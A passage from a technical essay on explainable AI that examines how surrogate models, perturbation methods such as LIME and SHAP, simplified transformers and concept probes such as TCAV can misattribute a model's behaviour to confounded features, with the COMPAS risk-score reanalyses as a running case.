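Because so many of the 20-year-olds are black, the line is on average 0.2 points too low for black defendants and 0.2 points too high for white ones. A linear surrogate that includes race can reduce these errors, and least squares gives race a weight of 0.43 points. The formula is the same as for the colour weight, but the part that the surrogate can't fit is now the bend in the age curve. If the numbers of black defendants were 70, 50 and 30, falling in equal steps, race would be unrelated to the line's errors and would get a weight of zero.

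ProPublica grouped age into three brackets. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), a preprint of the reanalysis, said ProPublica had used a straight line for age, and the published version corrected this. Brackets cause a similar problem to a straight line because they treat everyone under 25 alike. On the fitted curve, the lowest violent score is 0.92 points higher at 18 than at 24. If 60% of the black defendants under 25 were 18 and the rest were 24, and the proportions were reversed for white defendants, race would appear to add 0.18 points to black defendants' scores.

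Black defendants in Broward County were younger overall than white defendants, according to the preprint, so the brackets could well have inflated the race coefficient. The brackets probably matter less for the general score, whose curve drops by only 0.34 points between 18 and 24. We can't tell from this how much of the 0.477 comes from the brackets.

### What race adds once age is gone

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from every defendant's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They used a linear model and three more flexible methods. The table gives the root mean square error (the typical size of a prediction error) in raw points.

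| Score and features | Linear model | Random forest | Boosting | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| General, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, there was one without race that predicted almost as well. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, after allowing for age and criminal history.

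The table is weaker evidence against a race effect than it looks. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by between 1.7% and 3.2%, and even a fair-sized effect can reduce the error only slightly. For the linear model of the general score, the average squared error fell from 0.328 to 0.316. If a constant difference between black defendants and everyone else produced that whole reduction, the difference would be at least 0.22 raw points. On the fitted curve, that is as much as the score changes over four years of age for a defendant under 33.

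But a difference of 0.22 points would not show that COMPAS uses race either. Rudin and colleagues had all four items of the general score's criminal history subscale, but none of the 22 items on substance abuse or on work and education. For the violent score, they had 11 of 26 items. They expected the missing subscales to be highly correlated with race. If so, race could be a proxy for answers that COMPAS does use.

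In the same analysis, criminal history predicted little of what remained of the scores after age was subtracted, although it contributes to both scores according to the developer's documentation. Rudin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including flawed records and differences in how the county calculates the subscales. Whatever the reason, if the method could barely detect the effect of criminal history, its failure to find much of a race effect is weaker evidence that race has little effect.

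### Replies from the developer and ProPublica

The reanalysis also assumes that the effects of the inputs to the secret formula add up, and that only the two age terms can lower the score. If age affected the scores of people with long records differently, the lowest scores would show only its effect on people with clean records. The reanalysis further assumes that, at most ages, at least one person has the minimum on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this only for the subscales they had data on, and they acknowledge that only the designers can verify their hypotheses.

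Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the developer in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. This is a large concession because it suggests that the score may use a nonlinear age term that the published formula leaves out.

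They also raised a good objection to how Rudin and colleagues tested whether the curve had removed the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues had compared predictions of the remainder with and without age, and found almost no difference. But both sets of predictions used age at first arrest, which is correlated with age and could have supplied much of the same information. The two sets might therefore have agreed even if the remainder still depended on age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. That weakens the objection but does not rule out a combined effect with other features.

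Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reanalysis had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer, so at least part of the trouble had come from the data.

ProPublica had already defended its regression against Northpointe's earlier criticism that the model was misspecified, meaning that it had the wrong form. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the aim was to test whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other variables, and maintains that those variables could not explain the gap. That is true only of the variables as ProPublica entered them, with age in three brackets. The race coefficient still usefully describes how scores differed between black and white defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but it does not show what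 caused the difference.

### Two other attempts on the same score

The age brackets can't fully explain the race effect, because it persists in a surrogate with a flexible age curve. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fitted an additive surrogate with such a curve to ProPublica's data, and trained a second additive model to predict who actually reoffended. The surrogate still assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white ones, than the second model did. Something other than the shape of the age curve must contribute to this difference, either COMPAS itself or the missing inputs.

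Their evidence suggests that missing inputs are at least part of the explanation. On the scale from 1 to 10, the typical error was 2.11 points for the linear surrogate, 2.01 for the additive one and 2.02 for a random forest, so extra capacity hardly helped. Adding 3,000 defendants also made little difference, reducing the error from 2.00 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for this situation. If the data lack a feature that the target model uses and that also predicts reoffending, the surrogate and the model of reoffending should both do badly on the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which is weak but clearly above zero. For three other scores, the correlation was close to zero.

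One of those three was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police department had released 16 features and said the score used only eight. Tan and colleagues gave their surrogate all 16, and it assigned no importance to the unused eight, which included race and sex, although those features helped predict actual shootings. So when the data contain the features the target model uses, a surrogate can ignore other features, even ones that predict the outcome.

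The COMPAS surrogates disagree about age. Tan and colleagues' surrogate assigned low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, whereas in the reanalysis the minimum score for each age is highest at 18 and 19. Only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20, so any estimate for those ages is unreliable. Rudin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to missing inputs, because a surrogate fitted without some survey answers may distort the effect of age to compensate.

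When several surrogates fit about equally well, an analyst can report how much all of them rely on a feature instead of choosing one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

$$\mathrm{MR}(g) = \frac{\text{average loss of } g \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{average loss of } g}$$

where the loss measures prediction error and scrambling means exchanging the feature's values between people at random. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The analyst chooses a class of models and a tolerance $\epsilon$, keeps every model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's, and reports the lowest and highest reliance among them. A wide range means that the fit alone cannot settle how much the target model uses the feature.

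Fisher and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS with a broad class of flexible models. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though they could still have a moderate effect. This conclusion requires the class to contain at least one well-fitting model that relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS does.

That assumption fails in the two-patch example. The best linear surrogate has an average squared error of 0.36, which rises to 1.64 when colour is scrambled, so its reliance on colour is about 4.6. Every linear surrogate with an error within 10% of the best has a reliance between about 3.5 and 5.0. This range is narrow, but all of it is wrong for the target model, which ignores colour. No linear surrogate that ignores colour fits well enough to be included.

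Correlated features can also make the range very wide. Fisher and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which scrambles a feature only among people who match on all the others. For race, this measures how much a model relies on information that the other features don't provide. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so estimating this measure requires further assumptions.

### Replacing the black box or documenting the approximation

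Rudin concludes from the case that courts should not use black boxes for such decisions. She argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other surrogate leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She also rejects the usual defence that black boxes predict better. On the Broward County data, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can see that it does not use race. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

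The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova objected in a commentary on the reanalysis that a simple model may not make some kinds of bias, such as bias from unrepresentative data, any easier to detect. Her point holds for the three rules, because a reader can see that they do not use race but not whether the arrest records behind them are fair. Rudin and colleagues answer that an interpretable model would often make bias much easier to find, and that openness also helps people spot typing errors and challenge their scores.

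A more practical difficulty is that only those who choose the model can use Rudin's remedy. A court can stop buying a secret score, but a defendant or journalist cannot replace it and may have only an approximation to work with.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are more willing to keep such approximations, provided that their limits are documented and users understand them. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided the properties of a scientific model into those known to match the real system, those known not to match it, and those whose status is unknown. Users need to know which properties belong to each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers in explainable AI generally avoid testing their approximations and establishing where they hold.

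By that standard, the status of ProPublica's race coefficient was unknown. ProPublica published its data and code, which Rudin and colleagues say allowed them to find the problem with the age brackets. ProPublica could also have disclosed that its analysis lacked the questionnaire answers, but it could not have fixed this without the company's data.

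## Fitting and scoring a surrogate on inputs where features go together

A surrogate's fidelity score depends on the inputs used to compare it with the target model. The rule "red means fire engine" has a fidelity of 98% on the collection of 1,000 photographs because only 20 of them show white fire engines or red ambulances. In a collection where half the vehicles broke the pattern, the same rule would score 50% against the same target model.

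Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds this dependence into the definition. For a target model $f$ and a surrogate $g$ that both output probabilities, the disagreement is

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs on which the analyst wants the two to agree. It need not be the distribution that the analyst used to fit the surrogate. Confounded features can cause trouble in both places.

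### Held-out data from the same source

Analysts usually score a surrogate on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. New photographs from the same source have the same correlation between colour and class, so this check doesn't catch a surrogate that relies on colour.

Suppose colour and ladder disagree on a share $d$ of the inputs. The overall disagreement between surrogate and target model is then a weighted average:

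$$D_\mu = (1-d)\,D_{\text{features agree}} + d\,D_{\text{features disagree}}$$

A surrogate that uses colour and an otherwise identical one that uses the ladder give the same outputs wherever the two features agree, so only the second term can make their scores differ. In the photographs $d$ is 2%, so getting every exception wrong lowers a rule's fidelity by only two percentage points. If one photograph in 1,000 were an exception, a held-out set of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the two surrogates would score exactly the same.

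Lakkaraju and colleagues scored surrogates on the training data and again on deliberately shifted data, and reported the percentage drop in fidelity. This is better than reporting a single fidelity score. But a shift exposes a spurious feature only if it separates that feature from the one the target model uses, and an analyst who doesn't know which feature the model uses can't be sure the shift separates them.

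Oh and Jin analyze the limiting case, in which two features agree on every population available for testing. Their argument is about whether a model has learned how a disease works, but it also applies to whether a surrogate has captured how a target model works. They begin with networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the left and right markers on the images. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

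Patient positioning during the X-ray may be a harder case, because its relationship with the diagnosis was consistent in both datasets studied. If positioning and disease agree in every available patient, a model that relies on positioning makes the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease. Validation cannot distinguish the two models, because it measures only how closely predictions match outcomes. Testing on another population exposes the problem only if positioning and disease do not always agree there.

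The same holds when the target model's output replaces the diagnosis. Surrogates built on either feature have the same fidelity, no matter how many inputs the analyst collects.

Oh and Jin point out that a single sick patient who lies on the table as healthy patients do would settle the matter. No such patient turns up in the limiting case, so researchers have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike. An analyst with a surrogate is better off in one respect, because the deciding case requires only the target model's output, not a true diagnosis, and the analyst can get that output for any input that can be constructed. It remains doubtful whether the output on a constructed input tells us anything about the model's behaviour on real ones.

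### Recorded, reweighted and artificial inputs

The same problem arises when fitting the surrogate, because recorded data preserve the correlation. The analyst can give exceptions more weight, but only if the records contain some. Counting each of the 20 unusual vehicles 49 times gives them the same total weight as the other 980, and colour then has no relationship with class. The colour rule's weighted fidelity falls to 50%, the ladder rule's stays at 100%, and a linear surrogate gives colour no weight even if it has no input for the ladder. However, half the total weight now comes from 20 photographs, and the analyst has to suspect colour beforehand.

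The more common approach is to generate inputs by changing each feature independently of the others. This helps because a surrogate gives colour no weight when colour is independent of everything the target model uses. LIME works this way. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear surrogate, combines parts of the input being explained with rows from a background dataset, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

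Changing features independently also produces inputs unlike anything in the data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of cutting "The movie was bad" to "movie bad". A classifier trained on natural text may respond unpredictably to such fragments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that a model extrapolates on inputs far from its training data. A surrogate fitted to the resulting outputs may describe them accurately and still be wrong about how the model treats the inputs people care about. For example, a photograph classifier that ignores colour in ordinary pictures could react to colour when half the picture is grey.

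An adversary can also exploit the gap between real and artificial inputs to hide a model's bias. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier work in which an adversary did this, making LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model.

Burger measured how often perturbation produces unusual inputs. The first test used two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95, and an input counted as unusual if it was less probable than about 90% of genuine ones. With noise half as large as the features' natural spread, 38.3% of independently perturbed inputs were unusual. When the noise had the same correlation as the features, only 1.2% were. In measurements of breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, and 66.4% of inputs were unusual with independent noise, compared with 11.7% with correlated noise. For radius and texture,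 which are only weakly correlated, about 7% were unusual with either method.

However, noise that preserved the correlation still produced impossible inputs. Burger also perturbed census records with five numerical features: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours of work. Independent Gaussian noise violated physical constraints in 72.9% of the generated records, and correlated noise did so in 73.2%. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. For a person who has zero for both, independent noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the copies.

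These figures are not LIME's error rate. LIME's own generator violated the physical constraints in only 0.2% of cases, though on a different set of six census features, of which only age and hours were numerical. Drawing whole records from the 150 nearest real ones produced no violations, but those records keep any correlations present in the neighbourhood.

A possible compromise is to have a second model generate realistic variations. *LIME-LLM* uses a language model to write fluent alternatives to a text while changing only the feature of interest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* favours keeping perturbations realistic in this way, but warns that someone then has to validate the second model too. If colour and ladder always appear together in plausible photographs, only implausible photographs can distinguish a model that uses one from a model that uses the other, and a generator that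 reproduces the data perfectly will never produce them.

Burger advises choosing inputs to suit the question. To explain how a model treats plausible records, researchers should use plausible records. They can use less plausible inputs to study hypothetical changes, as long as they disclose this.

### Where in the neighbourhood the errors fall

Another problem is that a local surrogate can get most of its score from inputs far from the one it is meant to explain. Burger tested this on 2,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Burger picked 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 perturbed copies of each, and scored it on another 4,500.

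| Distance from the explained input | Share of scoring inputs | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained input was twice that across the whole neighbourhood. The overall figure is a correct average, but over three-quarters of the scoring inputs lay in the outer region, where the surrogate did best. All 50 explained inputs were on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary inputs.

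Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found much the same with LIME and a random forest on data of the same shape. LIME's surrogates agreed with the forest less near the explained input than over a wide area. Surrogates for inputs in quite different places had similar slopes, which suggests they described the overall shape of the forest's decision boundary. An explanation can therefore show a feature that matters across the whole dataset in place of the one that matters for the prediction being explained.

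To fix this, they sampled around the nearest point with a different predicted class, so that the surrogate would learn the relevant part of the decision boundary. Average local fidelity rose from 0.89 to 0.97 on the crescents and from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset. On the credit data, giving distant samples less weight raised fidelity only to 0.70.

The last column of Burger's results is what Burger calls Target-Model Skill, which borrows an idea from weather forecasting. It compares the surrogate with a reference predictor $r$ on the same inputs:

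$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the target model, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the surrogate is worse than the reference. Burger's reference was a constant, the average of the network's outputs on the fitting inputs. If the constant is instead the average over the scoring inputs, the skill is R². The score is useful because even a poor surrogate can have a small disagreement with the target model when the target model's output hardly varies.

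A surrogate can still get a higher skill score by using a spurious feature. When the target is the model that takes a majority vote of 11 bits and the reference is the best linear surrogate without colour, adding colour and refitting gives a skill of 0.37. Randomising the colours and scoring the same two surrogates again lowers the skill to −0.93. With a well-chosen reference, the score measures how much colour helps the surrogate, but on confounded inputs colour helps even when the target model ignores it.

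### Similar scores for different explanations

Burger's third experiment changed only the inputs used to fit the surrogate, keeping the target model and the scoring inputs fixed. The target was a random forest trained on six features of the census records. For each of 250 people, Burger sampled 1,500 records from that person's 150 nearest neighbours and fitted a linear surrogate with LIME's procedure. Burger then fitted other surrogates to the same records after independently shuffling some or all of the columns, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the relationships between features.

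Shuffling every column changed the feature with the largest weight in 20.4% of the explanations. Some of that is ordinary sampling variation, since drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed it in 8.0%. The mean squared disagreement on real held-out neighbours rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, so fidelity alone would give an analyst no reason to prefer one set of explanations over the other.

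The shuffling was a mild test. A detector of unusual records flagged 4.2% of the original samples and 4.8% of the shuffled ones, so the neighbourhoods probably contained little correlation to break. LIME's own generator had a much larger effect, changing the top feature in 90.0% of cases, but it also raised the disagreement to 0.0172. It both samples from a wider area and treats features as independent, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Burger acknowledges that the experiment also doesn't show which explanations were right.

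Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the Tan and colleagues who studied COMPAS, tried to measure wrong explanations directly in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*. They use the term "explanatory inversion" for an explanation that works backwards from the output, attributing it to features that correlate with it whether or not they influence it. They trained models on artificial data and then, only at test time, added a feature correlated with the output. In tables of numbers, they replaced a useless feature with a noisy copy of the output. In images of circles and squares, they put a bright pixel in the corner of images from one class. In sentences that the model classified by the presence of "apple" or "banana", they inserted words such as "peach".

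Their inversion score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. It combines two quantities: how strongly changes in a feature's attribution follow changes in the output, and how poorly the attributions match the effect of masking each feature.

| Target model | LIME, before | LIME, after | SHAP, before | SHAP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tables | 21.8 | 39.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Neural network, tables | 26.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
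| Neural network, images | 53.8 | 62.1 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Small language model, text | 58.0 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 70.8 |

On the tables, where Tan and colleagues knew each feature's true importance, the similarity between the attributions and the true values fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. This similarity is a clearer measure than the inversion score, and it changed much less.

Correlation probably did not cause these changes. LIME fits each surrogate to copies of a single input and varies their features independently, so a correlation across the test set should not affect the surrogate. The target models may instead have responded to the added feature. The image network had never seen a bright corner pixel in training, so it had not learned to ignore one. A language model that looks for apples and bananas could easily react to a peach. If it did, an explanation that names "peach" describes the model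 correctly.

When the true relationship was a sum of two features, the added feature made almost no difference, and no inversion score was above 1.9. This fits the idea that a linear surrogate with the right inputs leaves nothing for a spurious feature to explain. But a sum is also easy to learn exactly, so the target models may have responded less to the other features.

Tan and colleagues propose a correction that changes each feature slightly, without changing the prediction, and shrinks any attribution that varies a lot as a result. If $a$ is the original attribution and $\delta$ is its average change, the new attribution is $a/(1 + \lambda\delta)$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1. On average, the correction reduced the rise in the inversion score by 1.8 points, but for LIME it made the rise larger in three of the five settings. Because the formula shrinks only unstable attributions, it leaves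 stable spurious ones untouched.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar brackets

A cleaner test requires a task with known rules and test inputs that differ from the training data in a controlled way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with attention, a step that compares a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions and draws information from the best matches.

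Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors, as researchers often do to plot or interpret them. They ran 1,000 training strings through the network, found the few directions along which the vectors varied most, and discarded the other directions. They left the rest of the network unchanged. This gave them a simpler stand-in for the network, which they could run on any string and compare with the original.

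When reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The strings with familiar patterns were also shorter, but Friedman and colleagues tested short and long strings with new patterns separately, and the gap appeared on the short ones too.

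The errors suggest that the simplified versions kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. One prominent direction in the vectors encodes this parity, and on unfamiliar strings the simplified versions tended to attend to a position that was wrong by an even number of places. In familiar strings, parity was apparently a good enough substitute for exact depth. The network does encode parity, so this is not strictly a spurious explanation. But the score on familiar inputs did not reveal the substitution, just as it does not reveal the use of colour in place of a ladder.

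Simplification didn't always make the model worse. In another version, the researchers forced all the attention onto the single best match, which requires no data. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone relying on the simplified version would therefore have overestimated the network's accuracy on those strings.

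Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

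More deeply nested Java showed no such gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the type of bracket is correlated with other features of the context. If so, the simplified model could lose the ability to match brackets and still predict the right one from those confounded features.

The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might narrow the gap. That would help with features rare in the data, but less with features the network represents only weakly.

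### Simplifications that keep the easy feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that a network can represent a feature weakly even when it has learned that feature perfectly. They trained networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is the same kind of rule as the comparison of two patches. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in activations than the hard one.

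The researchers then kept only the directions with the most variation. With two directions, the simplified network had perfect accuracy on the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one, where accuracy didn't improve until they kept at least four. If they had tested only the easy feature, they would have missed the loss of the hard one, which is half of what the network computes.

In a follow-up on neuroscience, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explains over 50% of the variation and the hard one about 5%. The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. A network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce the strongest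 signals and overlook others that matter as much. Confirming that a strong feature affects the output doesn't show whether the researchers have missed another.

Networks tend to represent easy features more strongly, partly because they usually learn them first. Training on the hard feature first reduced this bias but didn't remove it. However, some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and certain training settings slightly reversed the bias. An analyst therefore can't correct for it by assuming that the weakly represented features are always the complicated ones.

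### The linearity score and what it leaves out

Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* gives a network a linearity score, which is the R² of the linear surrogate that best fits the network's outputs. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces most of the variation in those outputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on $x\sin(x)$, which no straight line fits well between −4 and 4. The network fit the data with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01.

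The more interesting result came from data on medical insurance costs, where the linearity score was 0.92.

| Model | R² against the actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but did worse than an ordinary linear model. The 8% it missed included whatever non-linear structure gave the network its advantage over the linear model.

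The surrogate may have scored poorly for a second reason. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same records that Eshbaugh scored them on, a linear correction to the network could remove error equal to the 0.11 gap between them. The network's total error was only 0.13, so most of it would be linear. The surrogate would have reproduced that linear error but lost the non-linear part of the network's predictions, which more than offset it.

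A surrogate with a linearity score of 0.92 leaves 8% of the network's output unexplained. This gap counts against the surrogate as an explanation, because a feature that the network ignores can gain weight by predicting the missing part. The score limits how much of the output such a feature could account for, but doesn't rule out that the surrogate uses one. Low accuracy doesn't count against the surrogate, since a faithful account of a model has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

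Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices, with training data from the middle 80% of neighbourhoods by income. The linearity score was about 0.65 on those neighbourhoods but fell to 0.29 in the poorest 10%, so even the claim that a network is roughly linear holds only for a stated set of inputs. In the richest 10% the score was again about 0.65. The surrogate was more accurate than the network there, although it had been much less accurate on middle incomes. This higher accuracy is no reason to trust the surrogate more as an explanation, because it could only beat the network on those houses by disagreeing with it.

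## Linear probes and concept vectors that pick up the wrong feature

LIME and similar surrogates describe a model in terms of its inputs. For a network that takes in pixels, such an explanation can point to a patch of the picture but can't show whether the patch's colour or its texture mattered. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in a network's activations that match human concepts, such as stripes or redness, usually with linear probes. A probe can go wrong in much the same way as a surrogate, because images that share one feature often share others.

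### From example images to a TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether redness matters to a network's "fire engine" output. The analyst collects a set of images of red things and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the red side.

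So far the network's output has played no part. The analyst next takes images of fire engines and works out whether a small push along $v$ would raise the "fire engine" output. Let $a(x)$ be the activations for image $x$, and let $h$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to them to produce that output. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

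and the TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

A score of 1 means that a push towards red would raise the output for every fire engine, and a score of 0 means that it would raise the output for none. A random direction should score about 0.5 on average. Because the score counts only signs, a small positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use the size of the sensitivities instead.

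Any set of images yields a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In their experiments on two widely used image networks, this test removed some odd results, such as a high score for dots in the zebra class. Red came out as important for fire engines, but agreement with common sense is a poor check on this result because colour and class are confounded.

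Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew roughly which features the networks used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The caption named the class, except in a chosen share of pictures where a random word could replace it. A network that stayed accurate when they removed the captions must have used the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this evidence. However, they had shuffled all the other pixels in the images that defined the caption concept, so the caption vector couldn't pick up the picture that normally went with the caption. An analyst who collects examples from ordinary photographs doesn't have this protection. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

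### Bars whose colour the network ignores

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) tested TCAV on confounded data. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, was a co-author. Each image showed a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bar was red in 90% of the horizontal images and green in 90% of the vertical ones.

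With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Goyal and colleagues showed this by flipping the colour of the bar in each test image, without changing its position or width, and comparing the network's outputs. The prediction did not change, and the average effect of colour on the output (the causal concept effect) was zero. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0, the highest possible, which makes it a spurious explanation of the network's predictions.

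When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, the TCAV score was zero, which Goyal and colleagues read as no importance. They then varied the proportions:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Effect of colour on output | TCAV score for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
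| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The network in the second row ignores colour but has a higher score than two of the networks that respond to it strongly. An analyst who saw only the last column could not tell which of the three ignores colour. Photographs gave similar results. In one test, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into 60% of bathroom pictures and 40% of shower pictures. The object changed the network's output by 0.13 on average, but the object's TCAV score was 0.72.

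The first row of the table is surprising because a 60–40 split is a correlation of only 0.2. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes recovered concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and then got worse. Both results can be true because a probe for colour can point almost entirely towards colour and still lean slightly towards orientation.

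Suppose the network's output depends only on orientation and rises at a constant rate $s$ as the orientation activation increases. If the colour vector has a positive component $v_o$ along orientation, the sensitivity is $S = s\,v_o$ for every image. The TCAV score is then 1 whether $v_o$ is 0.9 or 0.01. Retraining the vector with new random images doesn't help if the red examples keep the same excess of horizontal bars, because $v_o$ will be positive each time. The t-test would then show a significant effect of colour.

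### A probe can lean even when the concept is easy to read

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a colour probe trained in a common way can use orientation even when colour is plainly readable in the activations. A surrogate fitted by least squares, by contrast, gives colour no weight when its other inputs reproduce the target exactly.

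Their lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The activations divide into separate coordinates for the concept and for the network's main task, and training the probe doesn't alter them. A linear rule can classify every training example correctly from the concept coordinates alone. The probe's boundary passes through the origin, and training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if the data are separable and training runs long enough.

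The remaining assumption introduces the confounding. It concerns the training examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept coordinates. The main-task coordinates must also be able to separate these examples by concept label. According to the lemma, the probe with the largest margin then gives weight to the main-task coordinates.

An example with four bars shows why. Let $c$ be the colour activation, positive for red, and $o$ the orientation activation, positive for horizontal.

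| Bar | $c$ | $o$ | Distance from boundary, rule $c$ | Distance from boundary, rule $2c + o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red horizontal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Green vertical | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Red vertical | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Green horizontal | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1.34 |

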